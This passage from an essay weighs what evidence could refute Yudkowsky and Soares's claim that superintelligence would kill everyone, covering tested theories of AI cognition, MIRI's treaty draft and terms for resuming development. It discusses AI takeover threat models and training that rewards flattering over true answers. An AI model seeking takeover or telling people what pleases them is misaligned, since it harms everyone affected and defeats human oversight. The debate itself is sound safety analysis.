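Yudkowsky has said more generally that he could be wrong. On April Fools' Day 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, he published *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, and was coy about whether he meant it. He thought humanity's chances of survival were so low that they would still round to 0% if doubled. He therefore proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds, so that a project would earn about one bit of "dignity" whether it raised the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 1% to 2%.

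In that post, he treats survival as probably requiring his model of the world to be wrong in a helpful way. He advises people to be ready to use such a surprise wherever it appears, and warns them against betting everything on one comfortable assumption. He admits that he may be mistaken, but doesn't say which surprise would be enough to change his mind. Nobody can list surprises in advance, but he could have said which of his assumptions would help most if it were false.

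Yudkowsky came closer to saying what would change his mind in *AGI Ruin*. At the end of its list, he describes what a surviving world would look like. It would have plans, and the people in charge would look for flaws in those plans themselves instead of leaving that to critics. Many of the talented people who now go into fields like string theory would work on alignment. People could observe all of this without any superintelligence, and no laboratory test could fake it.

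These signs concern the half of the lag claim about the research field. OpenAI's decision to let outside investigators study the July attack is a small sign, though a company with good habits would have looked for the flaw before the attack. But Yudkowsky says humanity would still die in many of the better worlds, because the problem is so hard to solve on a first try. So even a transformed field would only lower his estimate of the risk.

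### What a tested theory of cognition would add

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a way for evidence from Before to count. In the book's online supplement, they write that engineers sometimes can't test in the conditions that matter, but occasionally succeed on the first try anyway when they have robust tools and strong predictive theories. For AI, such a theory would be a theory of cognition that links what researchers see in a weak AI to what a strong one would do.

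Physicists once used a theory in this way. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might start a fusion reaction in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Nobody could test that safely. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the burning air would lose heat much faster than the reaction could supply it. They relied on theories of nuclear reactions and radiation that physicists had checked in laboratories, and the first bomb test, in July 1945, didn't ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, however, American designers expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six megatons of TNT, and it released fifteen. Their theory was excellent, but it left out an important reaction in one of the two kinds of lithium in the fuel, which they had thought would contribute almost nothing.

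A theory of AI minds would also have to cover how those minds change as models become more capable. Researchers could start testing such a theory now. Before giving a new model some power for the first time, such as permission to edit its training code, they could record what the theory predicts it will do, then check whether it does. A long run of correct predictions, each about a more capable model with a new power, would be evidence gathered Before about how AIs would behave After.

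By Laplace's rule, researchers would need eighteen correct predictions in a row to bring the chance of an error on the next one down to 5%. To meet the fifty percent standard in Yudkowsky's 2022 preamble, they would need only one, since the rule then gives a one in three chance of error. This absurd result shows that the number of correct predictions means little by itself. The rule treats every prediction as equally hard, but Yudkowsky thinks the one about the first AI that could really take over is much harder than the rest.

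The theory would also have to hold if people changed how they build AI. A reader told Barak that superintelligence might come from a new method, or from a mixture of new methods and larger versions of current ones. Barak replied that if someone expects an unknown breakthrough to build on today's capabilities and also make today's alignment methods useless, he has in effect decided that no evidence can change his mind. The reader denied this and said there was already evidence against the present methods. For example, the reader argued, people reward answers they like over true ones, so training on their ratings will teach the wrong thing.

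Barak's charge is therefore wrong in principle, since Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a good enough theory could connect the two periods, but he has a point in practice. They call any such theory "untested". If they mean that nobody has yet used a theory to predict how new models will behave in new situations, researchers can change that. If they mean that nobody can check the final prediction until an AI is able to kill everyone, no evidence could meet their standard, because every theory will be untested until it is too late. Bethe's calculation was also untested in the second sense. The supplement's remark about engineers suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a theory that had passed enough other tests, but they don't say which tests or how many.

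### Terms for resuming development

Evidence that lowers the risk from 95% to 60% would be important, but nobody would restart AI development because of it. MIRI would need much stronger evidence to support that. In the 2022 preamble on MIRI's copy of the list, Yudkowsky asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful AI won't kill literally everyone, and says he doesn't care what method anyone uses to get there. Sabien also puts the burden of proof on people who want to build superintelligence. He thinks they should have to show that they know how to do it safely, and that their critics shouldn't have to prove exhaustively that it's unsafe.

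In November 2025, MIRI published a detailed draft of an international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence until AI development can go ahead without the risks the draft describes. Those risks include extinction caused by a misaligned AI, instability between states, and misuse by malicious people. Disproving all three of MIRI's claims therefore wouldn't by itself meet the draft's terms, since an AI that does exactly what its owner wants could still start a war.

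"Without these risks" is a much higher standard than the one in the 2022 preamble, but the two are consistent. In 2022 Yudkowsky expected that if a careful team held back, a careless one would soon kill everyone, so almost any gamble was an improvement. During a halt that works, people can wait. How long they should wait depends on how quickly waiting lowers the risk. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 20% risk of extinction, that a year of research would cut this to 18%, and that there is a 1% chance each year that the halt collapses and somebody builds a lethal AI. Waiting a year and then going ahead carries a total risk of 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.18, or about 19%, which is slightly better than going ahead now. Once a year of research lowers the risk by less than about 0.8 points, waiting makes survival less likely.

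The example uses invented figures and leaves out the people who would benefit from AI in the meantime. But it shows that terms for resuming would have to include estimates of the remaining risk and of how quickly research is lowering it. MIRI puts the risk without a policy response at upward of 90%, but its phrase "without these risks" leaves open how small the remaining risk would have to be.

Under a treaty, the governments that signed it would also have to decide when the terms had been met, and they would presumably ask scientists. MIRI expects scientists to find it hard to agree about superintelligence before it exists. One defender of the book argued that this is why the present lack of agreement isn't evidence against MIRI, and compared the case to someone making a true but strange claim about the stars before telescopes. That is fair, but it creates a problem for the halt. If agreement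 is unlikely even when there is good evidence of danger, it may be just as unlikely when there is good evidence of safety. Governments might then wait forever for a consensus, or have to choose which experts to believe without one. Yudkowsky himself complains that no authority can tell people which parts of alignment are fatal to get wrong.

A reader told Barak that it would be useful for Yudkowsky and Soares to state their requirements. The reader guessed that they would ask for very good insight into how models work, good governance, and AIs that accept correction even on hard tasks, and that Barak would reject all this as too demanding. Someone else, defending the book, wrote that if people solve the alignment problem, there will no longer be one, and expected Soares and Yudkowsky to agree. They no doubt would, but that only restates the goal. The first reader's guesses are better because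 people could argue about each one.

### The bus and the cliff

Soares explained in 2026 that he meant the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a warning, although it seems to leave no room for evidence. A passenger might similarly say "if the bus goes off the cliff, we die" to get the driver to brake, without predicting that the bus will go over.

This corrects the common misreading that Yudkowsky and Soares are certain humanity is doomed. It also makes the word "everyone" a little less literal, since people occasionally survive when a bus goes off a cliff, and nobody would then call the passenger a liar. But it doesn't weaken the main claim. The passenger is still sure that the fall is deadly, and critics mainly object that Soares hasn't shown this about superintelligence, which they think may be dangerous but survivable.

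Good news about politics could make Soares far more hopeful without giving him any evidence about alignment. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence with current methods, and a 95% chance that everyone dies if they do. The overall risk from this is 76%. If a treaty halves the chance that anyone builds it, the risk falls to 38%, but the 95% stays the same. A defender of the book drew a similar distinction when a reviewer called it overconfident. He said the book argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, but not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it.

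If the driver in the warning brakes in time, nobody finds out whether the fall would have killed the passengers. Through no fault of Soares's, a successful halt would likewise leave the book's claim untested for as long as it lasted, and both sides could go on believing what they did before.

### Which claims have a stated condition

Yudkowsky has given a clear condition for abandoning only one of the three claims, the weak-system claim. A single counterexample would refute it. Anyone can propose one today, but people would still have to agree on whether it qualified.

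The only exception he describes to the no-retries claim is a science fiction scenario in which people get to go back four years and try again every time an AI destroys all the galaxies. A tool that caught lethal plans before an AI carried them out would be a more realistic way to get another chance. Such a tool would make the claim much less frightening but not false, because the claim is true by definition.

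He has not said what would refute the lag claim. He comes closest in the thirteenth item on the list, which gives the conditions under which it would help to provoke later problems early, in a laboratory. Researchers would have to foresee every dangerous problem, but it wouldn't matter if they also prepared for some that never appeared.

Researchers can observe whether they have provoked a problem and whether a remedy works on it, but it is harder to know whether their list of problems is complete. Software engineers sometimes estimate how many faults they have missed by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 50, and 20 are the same, then the second team has found half of the first team's faults. It has probably found about half of all the faults too, which means there are about 100 and the teams have missed about 30. AI researchers could do the same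 with alignment problems, and if two teams working separately kept finding the same ones, that would be some evidence that few were left. But the method assumes that each team had a chance of finding every fault. If a problem appears only in an AI more capable than any the teams can safely run, neither team will find it, and the estimate will leave it out.
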